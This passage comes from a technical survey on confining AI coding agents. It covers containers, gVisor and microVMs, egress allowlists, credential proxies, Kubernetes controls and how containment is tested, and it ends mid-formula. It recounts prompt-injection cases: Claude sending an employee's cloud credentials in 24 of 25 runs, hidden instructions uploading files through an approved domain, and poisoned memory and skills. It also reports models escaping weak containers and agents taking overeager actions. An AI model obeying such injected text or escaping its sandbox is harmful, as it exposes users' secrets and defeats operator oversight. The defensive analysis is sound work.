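Several companies and research groups have described how they confine the agents they run. Their accounts can show that a design is practical, and sometimes which parts of it broke in use, but they are much weaker evidence that it would resist a capable attacker. For example, *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes seven layers of control around its offensive-testing agents and says that none of them has escaped. It doesn't report an outside test, and it notes that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. It also doesn't give the number of escape attempts, which matters because even 300 independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of about 1% per attempt.

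### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

If the test suite in Mira's task opens a file of tax rates, it makes a system call, which is a request to a kernel. The three common kinds of isolation differ mainly in which program handles that request.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the code's system calls directly, so a kernel flaw could let the code escape. Operators can filter out system calls that a task doesn't need. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, according to Anthropic's deployment guide, and operators can write a stricter one.

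gVisor puts another program in between. This program, the Sentry, intercepts the test's system calls and handles them in its own code, much as a kernel would. To the host's kernel, the Sentry is an ordinary program that makes a limited set of system calls. An attacker would have to exploit the Sentry first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Pure calculation runs at almost full speed, but Anthropic's guide says that work which constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on subtle details of system calls, which causes compatibility problems.

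A microVM is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices. It has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the test's system call. The guest kernel reads data from its virtual disk through the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates the hardware. Code that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine and, as Prasakis explains, would have to escape the monitor to reach the host. Amazon uses a monitor called Firecracker for two of its cloud services, and the agent-sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use Firecracker.

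| Isolation | What answers a system call | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Every kernel function that the filter allows | Little |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, and the host calls it may make | Slow file operations; some build tools need adjustment |
| MicroVM | The guest's own kernel | The monitor and its simulated devices | A virtual machine to start and a guest kernel to maintain for each task |

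Recommendations differ on gVisor and full virtualisation. NVIDIA's security team recommends full virtualisation and considers gVisor's guarantees "potentially weaker". Anthropic's guide rates both as excellent when correctly set up, but warns that a virtual machine is only as strong as its hypervisor (the software that runs it) and simulated devices.

The choice of product seems to matter as well as the kind of isolation. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products by running the same heavy workload in each and counting the different system calls that reached the host's kernel. The product built on ordinary containers made 62, gVisor 41, and the three microVM products between 8 and 25. The paper also checks 14 kernel features linked to past attacks. Code could reach 11 of them in the container product, 5 under gVisor, and between 7 and 12 in the microVM products.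 A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM it may belong to the guest's kernel. The paper doesn't combine its results into one ranking, because operators weigh these properties differently. It also excludes attacks between customers and attacks on the orchestrator, two of the main concerns for Mira's service.

The age of the software varied even more. E2B's default self-hosted configuration had used the same Firecracker version for 399 days. An operator can therefore choose a strong kind of isolation and still run an outdated version of it.

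Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, even an up-to-date one, has too much attack surface to contain an agent skilled at hacking.

An ordinary container seems too weak to be the only barrier for a service that runs strangers' tasks on shared machines. NVIDIA notes that the delay from virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Operators can also combine containers and virtual machines, as GitHub does by running the agent's container inside a virtual machine, next to separate trusted containers for the firewall and the proxies.

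### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a different containment design for each of three products. The company chose each design partly based on how well the user could supervise the agent.

The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, never on the user's machine. Each session has its own temporary filesystem. This is the closest of the three to Mira's service and has a similar threat model, in which Anthropic has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers apart. Before launch, Anthropic's engineers spent most of their review effort on the newer parts built around gVisor, such as internal authentication and orchestration.

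Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. It originally asked for approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users began to approve these requests without much attention, so Anthropic added a sandbox built from operating system features. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write to its workspace, but it has no network access by default. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can result in a command running unsandboxed.

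Claude Cowork runs on the desktops of office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It therefore uses a full virtual machine, whose limits don't depend on the user's judgement. On the host, the virtual machine can access only a settings folder and a folder that the user selects. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or let the agent write to it but not delete from it. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

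Anthropic's engineers conclude that the standard components held in all three products and that the failures were in parts they had written themselves. This is one company's experience, and standard components can have undiscovered flaws. But Commey and Ghosh also found that the flaws in their own prototypes were in new code. The builders of Mira's service would probably gain more from reviewing their orchestrator and proxy than from reviewing gVisor again.

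### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent program ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside had the authority to exempt a command from the virtual machine's limits. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that the agent could still respond to the user and help diagnose the fault.

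Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the executed code can use. That seems right for commands, but the agent program also processes model outputs and tool results, which an outsider may have influenced. The agent program is now in effect part of the trusted computing base, because a flaw in that processing would be a flaw on the host.

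Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some had to run on the host to reach local databases. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software that a user chooses to install, so the virtual machine does not protect against a malicious one.

A hosted service also has to choose whether to run the agent loop in the same container as the code it generates. If it does, that container needs a route to the model. Otherwise, the container may need no outside connection. Podala Narasimha runs his agents in containers that can reach the model and runs the code they generate in separate sandboxes, which usually have no outside access. He also treats the agent's container as untrusted, which avoids the drawback of Cowork's arrangement.

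### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes and files on each computer for signs of an attack. Security teams at such companies found, when evaluating Cowork, that this software could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contains the agent also hides its activity, which appears as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

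An operator can recover some of this visibility by recording what crosses the boundary. GitHub logs network destinations at its firewall, model requests at a proxy and tool calls at a gateway. It also records some sensitive actions inside the agent's container. The boundary logs are better evidence, because the agent runtime doesn't control the components that write them. But those logs don't show what happened entirely inside the container, such as a test that the agent ran and then deleted.

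### Egress allowlists

With an egress allowlist, an operator lists the destinations a container may contact and blocks all others. A firewall normally enforces the list by comparing IP addresses, but a service's addresses can change while its name stays the same. Podala Narasimha therefore requires network rules based on names.

A proxy can check the hostname a program gives, but it can't see much else of an encrypted connection. According to Anthropic's guide, the program may reach a different host from the one it names. To check the request itself, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the operator to install the proxy's certificate in every container.

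Name lookups need control too, because a query for a name carries data outside even if no connection follows. Podala Narasimha's sample policy limits connections to a few destinations but lets the agent look up any name. Ghosh's virtual machine cannot make lookups. Instead, a program on the host looks up each name once, checks the address and connects to that address. It refuses addresses that belong to internal services, even if their names are on the allowlist.

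Each allowlist entry gives the agent access to every operation that the destination will perform for the container, and G(T) in the containment property includes them all. After data left Cowork through an approved domain, Anthropic began to think of each entry as a "capability grant". An entry for the code host, for example, may let the agent upload to a stranger's account as well as download Mira's repository. To narrow that access, a proxy has to check the account and the operation as well as the destination.

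In OpenAI's Codex service, a set-up script uses internet access to install packages, and the agent then starts without internet access by default, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. This suits a task like Mira's, but it means trusting what runs during set-up, since a malicious package could make connections before the restriction begins.

### Credential proxies

Codex also removes secrets before the agent starts, so only the set-up script can use them, for example to download a private package. If that script wrote a password to a file, the agent could read it later, because both run in the same container. Removing secrets also doesn't help when the agent needs a credential throughout its task, such as the one for calling the model.

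A credential proxy can provide that access. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key outside the container. For calls to the model, the operator can give the agent program the proxy's address instead of the provider's. The proxy receives the request unencrypted, adds the key and forwards it over an encrypted connection. Requests to other services are often encrypted before they reach the proxy, so the operator must either let the proxy decrypt them or provide a tool outside the container that makes the requests for the agent.

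Ghosh's version gives the agent a placeholder for the secret. His proxy replaces it with the real secret only in one specified field of requests to the hosts assigned to that secret. On traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real secret from replies.

The proxy has its own authority, which an agent could misuse. Suppose the proxy adds the service's code-host token to any request to the code host. The agent can't read the token, but it can do everything the token permits. The proxy should therefore attach a token limited to Mira's repository, or refuse requests outside her task.

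Some credentials have to stay in the container. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a program that connects a customer's environment to OpenAI using a key that the agent's code can read. OpenAI limits the risk by making the key work only for connecting environments. By the same reasoning, a callback token should work only for callbacks.

Files can also contain secrets, so the operator has to decide what the container may read. Coding tasks need many compilers and tools, so GitHub gives its agent a read-only view of almost the whole host and covers selected folders with empty ones. Ghosh copies in only the project's files and leaves out those whose names suggest credentials. His approach is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because the agent can't read a folder elsewhere on the host even if the operator forgets about it. Neither approach reliably catches a password in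 an ordinary source file.

### Terok's four safeguards

Terok, a program by Vyskočil and colleagues, combines four safeguards. They at first thought a container would be enough, but soon found problems it didn't solve.

- The container runs each task without administrator rights on the host. Users can choose a microVM instead, although this option is still experimental.
- The egress firewall blocks outbound connections that are not on the task's allowlist. It can ask the user about a new destination through a desktop notification.
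- The credential vault keeps keys encrypted on the host, protected by the computer's security chip if it has one. A proxy adds them to outgoing requests.
- The git gateway is a separate repository for each task, where the agent's commits wait for review.

Suppose Mira runs her task in Terok on her own machine. A request to the model would go as follows.

1. Before the task, Mira gives Terok her key for the model provider, and Terok stores it in the vault.
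2. The agent program in the container prepares a request containing her instructions and some of the code. It doesn't have the real key.
3. The vault's proxy intercepts the request and adds the key.
4. The request goes to the provider, which is on the allowlist.
5. The model's reply asks for a command, and the agent program runs it inside the container.

An injected instruction to send the key to a stranger would fail because the agent doesn't have the key, and the firewall would block any destination that isn't on its allowlist. The agent can still make requests that Mira pays for, since the vault protects the key but doesn't limit spending.

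A commit takes a different route.

1. Before the container starts, Terok copies the real repository into the gateway, using a login key from the vault.
2. The agent gets the code from the gateway, changes the tax rounding and commits the change.
3. It pushes the commit back to the gateway, which it sees in place of the real repository.
4. Mira compares the result with the original and decides which commits or files to accept.
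5. She sends the accepted changes to the real repository.

The agent can therefore delete a branch or rewrite history in the gateway without affecting the real repository. It also can't read branches that Terok has not copied. In Mira's hosted service, the patch becomes a pull request before anyone reviews it, and a build server may run the code immediately. With a gateway, a person can review the patch before any build server receives it.

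The paper on Terok describes how these parts fit together, but it reports no experiments, such as attacks on the firewall, tests of whether an agent can reach the vault, or trials of whether users notice harmful commits. Terok is open source, so others can test it.

### The reviewer's burden

The git gateway holds a change until a person judges whether it is safe, so Terok depends on careful review, which its developers admit is hard. They see an advantage in reviewing a finished result, because the user doesn't have to approve every step.

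That saves interruptions but leaves more to read at once. They claim that one benefit of autonomous agents is that a single user can run several in parallel. Suppose Mira runs six tasks that each change 300 lines an hour, and she can carefully review 300 lines an hour. Each hour of agent work then gives her six hours of reading. She can run fewer tasks, ask for smaller changes or read less carefully, and the last can happen without her deciding to do it. The three researchers cite a study by Siddiq and colleagues of more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests, which found that human review takes more effort, particularly for thorough security checks.

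Mira also has to review exactly what she forwards. Suppose the agent adds a file of customer data in one commit and deletes it in the next. Comparing the first and last versions would not show the file, but forwarding both commits would add it to the real repository's history. Mira could avoid this by forwarding the reviewed result as a single new commit. She should also read the change without running it, because her laptop probably has the credentials that the container lacked.

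Software can do part of the work by flagging changes to build scripts, running the original tests in a clean container and rejecting files unrelated to the task. A person still has to judge whether the new rounding rule is right.

### The controls that matter on Kubernetes

Large services often use Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines. Programs control the cluster through its API server, which can start and delete containers and reveal their secrets. An agent with broad access to the API server could change the system meant to contain it. Podala Narasimha's framework is for agents that administer clusters, but four of its controls also apply to a coding agent's container.

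The first measure is to withhold the service-account token, which identifies a program to the Kubernetes API server. Kubernetes puts one in each container by default. A coding task doesn't need the token, so the operator should turn off this default.

Network rules should deny all incoming and outgoing traffic by default, and the operator then allows the few connections the task needs. Blocking incoming traffic matters because another customer's container may be running in the same cluster.

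None of these connections should lead to the API server. Without a route, code that obtains a token can't use it from inside the container. The missing token and the missing route protect against the same harm, so an operator who gets one setting wrong is still protected by the other.

If the agent needs something from the cluster, such as a test service's logs, it should send the request through a gateway. A tool server behind the gateway holds the credentials and makes the request. The gateway has to check each request's details as well as the tool's name. In Podala Narasimha's example, a tool that sets the number of running copies of a program is generally useful, but setting the number to zero takes the program offline. He repeats some of these checks at the API server in case an agent gets around the gateway.

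The cloud provider affects how much of this an operator has to build. He reports that, as of late 2026, Google's Kubernetes service offers managed gVisor sandboxes and Microsoft's offers managed lightweight virtual machines. Amazon's has no managed equivalent, so its customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

Podala Narasimha has not tested whether his layers are as independent as he intends. He proposes testing this by switching off the layers above a given control and checking whether that control alone prevents the harm. Mira's operator could do this for the network by placing a valid token in a test container and confirming that the container still can't reach the API server.

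### State that outlives a task

When the orchestrator deletes a container, it removes the container's processes and private files. Anything the task wrote to a shared folder, a database or another service remains. If a later task reads it, the first task has affected the second, even though their containers never ran at the same time.

Codex caches prepared containers for up to 12 hours so that new tasks start faster. For business customers, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache. According to OpenAI, Codex saves the container after the set-up script finishes, so the cache does not normally include the agent's work. But if the script installed a malicious package, every task started from the cache would contain it. Deleting one of those tasks would not remove the package from the cache, so the customer would have to reset the cache.

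Some agents save notes about a project to memory and load them at the start of each session. If a stranger's instruction gets into the notes, the agent reads it again each time. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. Podala Narasimha proposes recording the source and trust level of every entry, keeping each customer's memory separate, and requiring a review before text from an untrusted source becomes a lasting memory.

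A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Suppose Mira's service keeps one store of skills for all tasks and lets agents improve them. An agent that has read a hostile README could change a script, which would run in other customers' containers. NVIDIA's team advises operators to block agents from changing skill files, even with the user's approval, so that a person has to make any edits directly.

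| Shared state | How it can affect a later task | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Container cache | The task starts with a harmful package already installed | Rebuild it regularly; separate customers |
| Memory | An old injected instruction returns to the prompt | Record sources; review entries before reuse |
| Skill store | The task runs a script that another agent changed | Make it read-only for agents |
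| Git gateway | The task starts from another agent's unreviewed branch | Create a new gateway from the reviewed main branch |

Long-lived containers cause similar problems even without a shared store. NVIDIA's team points out that they accumulate source code, passwords and tools from earlier work, which an attacker who later gained control could access. The team recommends a new sandbox for each task or, where that is too slow, rebuilding on a fixed schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines.

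The containment property already covers these cases, because a write to shared state is an effect outside the container. If Mira's task is allowed to write to the skill store, G(T) includes influencing every later task that loads a skill it wrote. For most coding tasks, the operator can leave out that grant.

Where agents need lasting memory, the operator should record which task wrote each entry and which tasks later read it. Podala Narasimha also recommends storage that the operator can restore to an earlier state. Restoring it removes a harmful entry from memory but does not correct patches from tasks that have already read the entry, so someone has to find those patches and review them again.

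## What tests and usage data measure

A service can use a model's training, a human reviewer or ordinary code to stop an agent from taking a harmful action. The designs for these safeguards are more developed than the published measurements of how much each one stops. Companies report rates from their own products, often without the number of cases, and researchers mostly test prototypes they built themselves.

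### How often injected instructions work

Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures how easily prompt injection steers a model. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt along the way. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

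A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but a service runs many tasks. Suppose 10,000 runs each meet one attack, and each attack succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the probability of at least one is

> 1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

If Mira's service starts 400 tasks an hour, it reaches 10,000 runs in 25 hours.

The expected number stays at 10 even if the attacks are not independent, but the probability of at least one success can change greatly. Suppose all 10,000 runs read the same poisoned README and the model reacts to it the same way every time. There is then a 99.9% chance that no run follows the instruction and a 0.1% chance that every run does. An operator would prepare differently for this than for independent attacks, because ten scattered failures a day need routine clean-up, while 10,000 at once could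 overwhelm the people who have to find and repair the damage.

The benchmark results may contain a sign of this. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5% of cases. The reported figure is lower, even though the attackers could learn from their failures. Rounding could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, would give about 5.8%. Or successes may cluster in a few scenarios where the model is weak, while it resists all 100 attempts in the others.

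The calculation also leaves out the fact that most real tasks involve no attack, which lowers the number of successes. But an attacker who finds a text that works will reuse it, and can practise on his own account before targeting anyone else. The benchmark measures how often the model follows the attacker's instruction. In a contained system, following it causes harm outside the container only if one of the task's grants permits it, so the rate of harm could be far lower than the benchmark's rate.

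### When the user supplies the attack

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like ordinary set-up work, but one part told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

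The rate was 96%, compared with about 0.1% for a single attempt on the benchmark. The difference probably comes from who appeared to be giving the instruction. Anthropic's model-level defences depend heavily on what the user wants, and in this case the user had supplied the text, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor would have followed the same script.

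Running one prompt twenty-five times measures how reliably that prompt works, which matters because one reliable prompt is enough for an attacker. It doesn't measure how many employees would fall for such an email, or how many other harmful prompts Claude would follow.

The theft showed that text from an authenticated user does not always express what the user wants. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only the environment could have prevented it, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing request. In Mira's service, the container never receives her cloud credentials, so an attacker using the same email could steal less, though her firm's source code would still be in the container.

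The prompt was still a hazard after the exercise. When staff shared it in the company's chat system, someone pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Approvals by people and by a classifier

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. This rate alone does not show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more useful, but Anthropic does not report it.

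Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of permission requests by 84%, which measures how much less often users are interrupted. Security also improves if the sandbox blocks something the user would have approved by mistake, or if users read the remaining requests more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't show whether either happened.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for the agent going off course instead of judging each step. This doesn't work if the user has stopped watching, as Mira may have done by closing the web page.

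Auto mode replaces many of these approvals with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The practical effect of these rates depends on how common overeager actions are. The table shows the results for two invented cases of 10,000 commands each.

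| | 100 overeager commands | 10 overeager commands |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager commands blocked | 83 | About 8 |
| Overeager commands missed | 17 | About 2 |
| Harmless commands blocked | About 40 | About 40 |
| Share of blocks that are false alarms | About a third | About five in six |

When overeager actions are rare, most of what the classifier blocks is harmless, and a person who reviews the blocked commands could get used to overruling it. The 17% miss rate also covers only a model's own overeager actions. An attacker who can test commands against the classifier might get more of them through. The figure can't be used to compare auto mode with people either, because nobody has the matching miss rate for users.

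*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) provides a larger set of usage data. It describes a system that gives each agent a private copy of the repository and asks a person for approval only when changes are about to return to the real one. Zhao used logs from 52 real coding-agent sessions, containing 28,087 tool calls, to calculate how many approval requests four different rules would have produced.

| Rule | Requests | Share of tool calls | Average per session |
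|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | 53.3% | 288 |
| Allow edits in the repository and a list of common commands | 8,016 | 28.5% | 154 |
| Work in a sandboxed copy and ask at each commit | 1,397 | 5.0% | 27 |
| The same, but approvals can last for a set time | 315 | 1.1% | 6 |

The list of common commands has limited use because 39% of the shell commands in the logs chained several commands together or contained a short program. A rule that recognises commands by their first words doesn't work for those.

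All the sessions came from one organisation, and the requests are calculated, so the data don't show how people would have answered them. The last step in the table, a lasting approval, removes requests about changes that can affect the real repository, whereas the step before it, working in a copy, removes requests about changes that cannot yet do so. Zhao's system still requests approval for changes to build scripts and similar files while a lasting approval is in force, but a harmful change to an ordinary source file could go through without review.

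Whatever the rule, somebody still has to review the finished patch. The extra effort that Siddiq and colleagues found in their 2026 study of agent-written pull requests is easier to measure than reviewers' accuracy, because a review doesn't record a harmful change that every reviewer missed. How often a reviewer like Mira would approve a harmful patch matters more to her firm, but the approval data from Anthropic and Zhao don't include that rate.

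### What the developers of five prototypes attacked

Engineers can test limits outside the model by sending harmful requests directly to the system that enforces them. The table compares five prototypes of such systems. The people who built each prototype also designed and ran its tests.

| Prototype | What they tested | Result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTAC, Commey | 74 scripted attacks | 58 blocked, 14 held for a reviewer, 2 succeeded | 4.0 ms per request; 8.5–18.4 ms for each program started |
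| Aegis OS, Zhao | 80 scripted attacks | None succeeded | About 6.7 ms per command |
| Tracekit Box, Ghosh | 13 end-to-end checks and 15 fuzzing programs | All checks passed; fuzzing found nine flaws, now fixed | Not measured separately |
| Sandlock, Wang and Zheng | Ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions | All ten followed the policy | About 5 ms at start-up |
| SideKernel, Prasakis | 23 tests of features that affect ease of use, with no attacks | 19 passed | Not measured |

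These results do not form a ranking, because passing ten simple checks is weaker evidence than stopping 72 of 74 attacks, particularly since Commey included the two that succeeded to show where his guarantee ends.

Commey and Zhao also ran their attacks against weaker defences and against no defence at all. With no defence, every attack succeeded in both studies by design, so this result confirms only that the attacks worked. A list of permitted tools failed to stop 66 of Commey's 74 attacks, and the same list combined with a sandbox for commands failed to stop 56. An imitation of the sandboxes in commercial coding agents failed to stop 68 of Zhao's 80 attacks when network access was allowed and 48 when it was blocked.

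Neither researcher ran the commercial sandboxes that those numbers make look bad, and the choice of attacks affects the totals. Of the 48 successes without network access, 10 involved reading or messaging across customers and 20 involved one agent's edits conflicting with another's. A sandbox for one developer's commands is not meant to prevent any of these. The 20 also seem to be ten conflicting commits scored twice, for whether half of the commit went through and for whether it overwrote a colleague's work. Similarly, 11 of the 56 successes in Commey's study concern signed requests and approvals, which the simpler arrangement doesn't have.

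Ablations, which repeat the attacks with one defence switched off, are more informative about the design. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent and kept everything else, all ten attacks that went around his broker succeeded. The broker's checks had not changed, but the system had lost complete mediation because the agent no longer had to pass through them.

When the reviewer answers approval requests attentively, 2 of the 74 attacks succeed against ZTAC. Removing the approval step raises that to 20, the largest effect of any single defence tested. With a reviewer who approves nearly everything, the number would be somewhere near 20.

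Two of his other defences appeared useless when he removed them one at a time, since no further attack succeeded. When he removed both, an attack that swaps one folder for another during a check succeeded in all ten trials. Either defence was enough to block this attack, so an operator who tested them separately might have discarded both.

Zhao's ablations gave a neater result, in that removing a component usually let through the kind of attack it was meant to stop. He acknowledges that this is partly because he wrote each category of attack with one component in mind. The exception was the rule that separates customers. When he removed it, only five of ten attacks succeeded, because the shared file store had its own check. The other five got through the messaging system, so he added a second check there.

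A test can also pass for the wrong reason. In an early Linux version of Aegis OS, a set-up error hid every workspace kept in the temporary folder, so two categories of attack failed without reaching the defence they were meant to test. Zhao found and reported the error. One protection against this is to test permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, as Wang and Zheng do. In their checks, a program fails to read a file outside its permissions and succeeds in reading one inside them, so a sandbox that prevented all reads would fail half the test.

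Fuzzing tests more cases than scripted attacks because it generates its inputs. Ghosh found nine flaws this way, six of them in the network proxy, which handles the real credentials. The most serious could have sent a credential to the wrong site while the record showed the right one, because the proxy did not ensure that a request went to the destination it had checked. Ghosh fixed this by making the proxy refuse requests with ambiguous destinations. One of the nine flaws turned up in a routine run after the main round of fuzzing had finished, so there may well be more.

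None of the five evaluations included attempts to break the operating system's isolation or the virtual machine underneath. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark released in March 2026, did examine isolation and found that language models could escape containers that had weaknesses such as misconfiguration.

### The cost in time and lost work

The measured delays are small compared with the time a model takes to reply. If Mira's task runs 200 commands and each takes an extra 18.4 ms, the longest delay Commey measured for starting a program, the enforcement adds 3.7 seconds. Zhao puts a typical model reply at 0.5 to 2 seconds, so 200 replies take 100 to 400 seconds, and the enforcement adds about 1% to 4% to that time.

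Network checks have a similar effect. In Sandlock, a short exchange of messages through the supervising program took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while an agent's calls to its model take a tenth of a second or more. Wang and Zheng also found that the Redis database handled as many requests inside Sandlock as outside it, within the variation between runs. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start and run a trivial command. This difference matters if an agent opens a new sandbox for each command, but a few hundred milliseconds would matter little to a service that starts one container for a whole task. Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary and recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine.

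Capacity could be a bigger problem than delay. Commey's broker handles one request at a time and completes at most about 300 small file reads a second. If 200 containers shared it, as they might in Mira's service, each would get about 1.5 reads a second. Commey built the broker for a single developer's machine, and the low delay he measured would not carry over to a busy server without changes.

Enforcement can also stop legitimate work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven full workflows. The failures involved creating a Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and using a shortcut for committing changes. Builds normally start other programs, but Commey forbids this because he couldn't guarantee that those programs would all end when the request did. The other arrangements he tested, except the one that kept his broker, completed all seven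 workflows. An operator under pressure from customers might relax the ban, and the attack results would then no longer describe the system in use.

Zhao's Linux tests have a similar gap. His sandbox needs a feature that Ubuntu 24.04 restricts by default for security reasons, and he lifted the restriction on the test machine. His results therefore describe a host with non-default settings. An operator could also lift the restriction, or write a narrower exception for the sandbox program, but either would change the default settings too.

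People who run agents on their own computers may not contain them at all if doing so is inconvenient. In Prasakis's informal survey, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents (38.2%) were running them in a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had not considered it and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Current and former users complained most often about networking and about having to set up their tools again. A third of the respondents worked in security, so he expects considerably lower use among developers in general.

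His comparison of sandboxes follows from those complaints. SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19 of the 23 tests, and three others passed 12. A pass means that the feature exists, even if it is unpleasant to use. SideKernel has had no formal security review. On a hosted service, Mira does not have to choose a sandbox, so adoption is not a problem. However, the operator decides how strict the sandbox is, and Mira cannot easily check.

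### Why blocked attacks do not prove containment

The containment property covers every behaviour b in B, the set of everything the agent runtime could do, and every effect in E(b). A blocked attack is only one behaviour in B. A single attack that causes an effect no grant permits would refute the property, but no number of blocked attacks can prove it, because B has no practical limit.

As with CrowdStrike's record of no escapes, a count of failed attacks gives only an upper limit on the success rate. If Zhao's 80 attacks had been a random sample of all possible attacks, that limit would be about 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. But he wrote them to exercise eight kinds of threat he had already thought of, and many are variations on one idea, such as ten attempts to write a file outside the workspace. An attacker doesn't choose at random either, and will look for behaviour that nobody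 tested.

The tests can also miss some effects. Each of Commey's attacks has an automated check that it reached its goal, for example by looking for a planted secret in a reply or a server's log. This is better than trusting the broker's answer, which could report a refusal after the damage was done. But an attack that misses its goal may still have another effect, such as altering a record, which a check for the stolen secret would not detect. Commey says his suite cannot be complete, and that extending it kept revealing new ways for one file to appear under another name.

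Testing with known attacks is also biased, because developers repair the flaws that the attacks expose and then run the same attacks again. A perfect score may show only that they fixed those flaws. Commey's system passed its existing attacks while it still contained the eight flaws he later found. The old attacks are still worth keeping because they show when someone has accidentally undone a repair.

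Scripted attacks cannot react as an opponent can. A trial with a capable agent, which Ghosh lists as future work, would add behaviours that the designer had not imagined. If the agent failed, the trial would still cover only what it tried in the time it had, and a later model might try something else.

Tests come closer to measuring the property when they state a rule and generate the inputs. Ghosh's rule, for example, was that his patch checker must list every file that git would change. Generated inputs can reveal a violation that nobody had described beforehand.

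The operator of Mira's service could test the callback the same way. Suppose the rule is that no message from one task's container may alter another customer's task. The operator starts two test tasks under different accounts and copies all of the second task's database records. While the second task sits idle, a program in the first container sends the orchestrator a few million generated messages, some valid and some malformed, in varying order. Any change to the second task's records means the orchestrator broke the rule, whichever message caused it. The operator must also confirm that the valid messages changed the first task as they should, since an orchestrator that crashed at the start would otherwise pass. The test would still miss violations caused by messages the generator never produces. It would also miss effects outside the database, such as a pull request in the wrong repository,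 so the operator would have to watch the code host as well.

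## What vulnerabilities and incidents show

A flaw found in a finished product has already got past the product's own tests, so it can reveal a mistake that the developers did not think to look for. Most published failures are vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could let someone cause harm. A few are incidents, in which harm occurred. Vendors usually patch a flaw once they know about it, but another team can build the same wrong assumption into new code, so knowing about the assumption is more useful to Mira's operator than knowing about the flaw itself.

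### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer clones a repository whose settings include a hook that runs automatically, intending to review a proposed change. Claude Code read those settings during start-up, so the hook would run before the question appeared. The other two cases were similar.

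The boundary in this case was between a stranger's repository and the developer's machine. Claude Code's builders had recognised that an unfamiliar folder might be hostile, but they treated reading its settings as harmless preparation. This meant that anyone who could add a hook to the repository could run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic fixed this by not reading project settings until the user accepts the folder. It advises other builders to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

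A hosted service that doesn't ask this question can still make the same mistake. Suppose Mira's orchestrator reads a file in her repository to decide which kind of container to start. The orchestrator is then processing text that outsiders may have written, and none of the container's limits apply yet. The operator could instead let Mira choose the container in her account settings, or read the file inside a container that has no permissions yet.

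### What an approved domain permits

Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so its egress allowlist included the API's domain. An outside party reported that files could leave through it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

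The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. The mistake was assuming that data sent to Anthropic's domain would stay between Anthropic and the user, because the domain doesn't identify which customer's account receives the data.

Let F(d) be the set of operations that a destination d offers, and K(d) the set of accounts it serves. If the proxy checks only the destination, an allowlist entry for d can add every pair in

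> F(d) × K(d)

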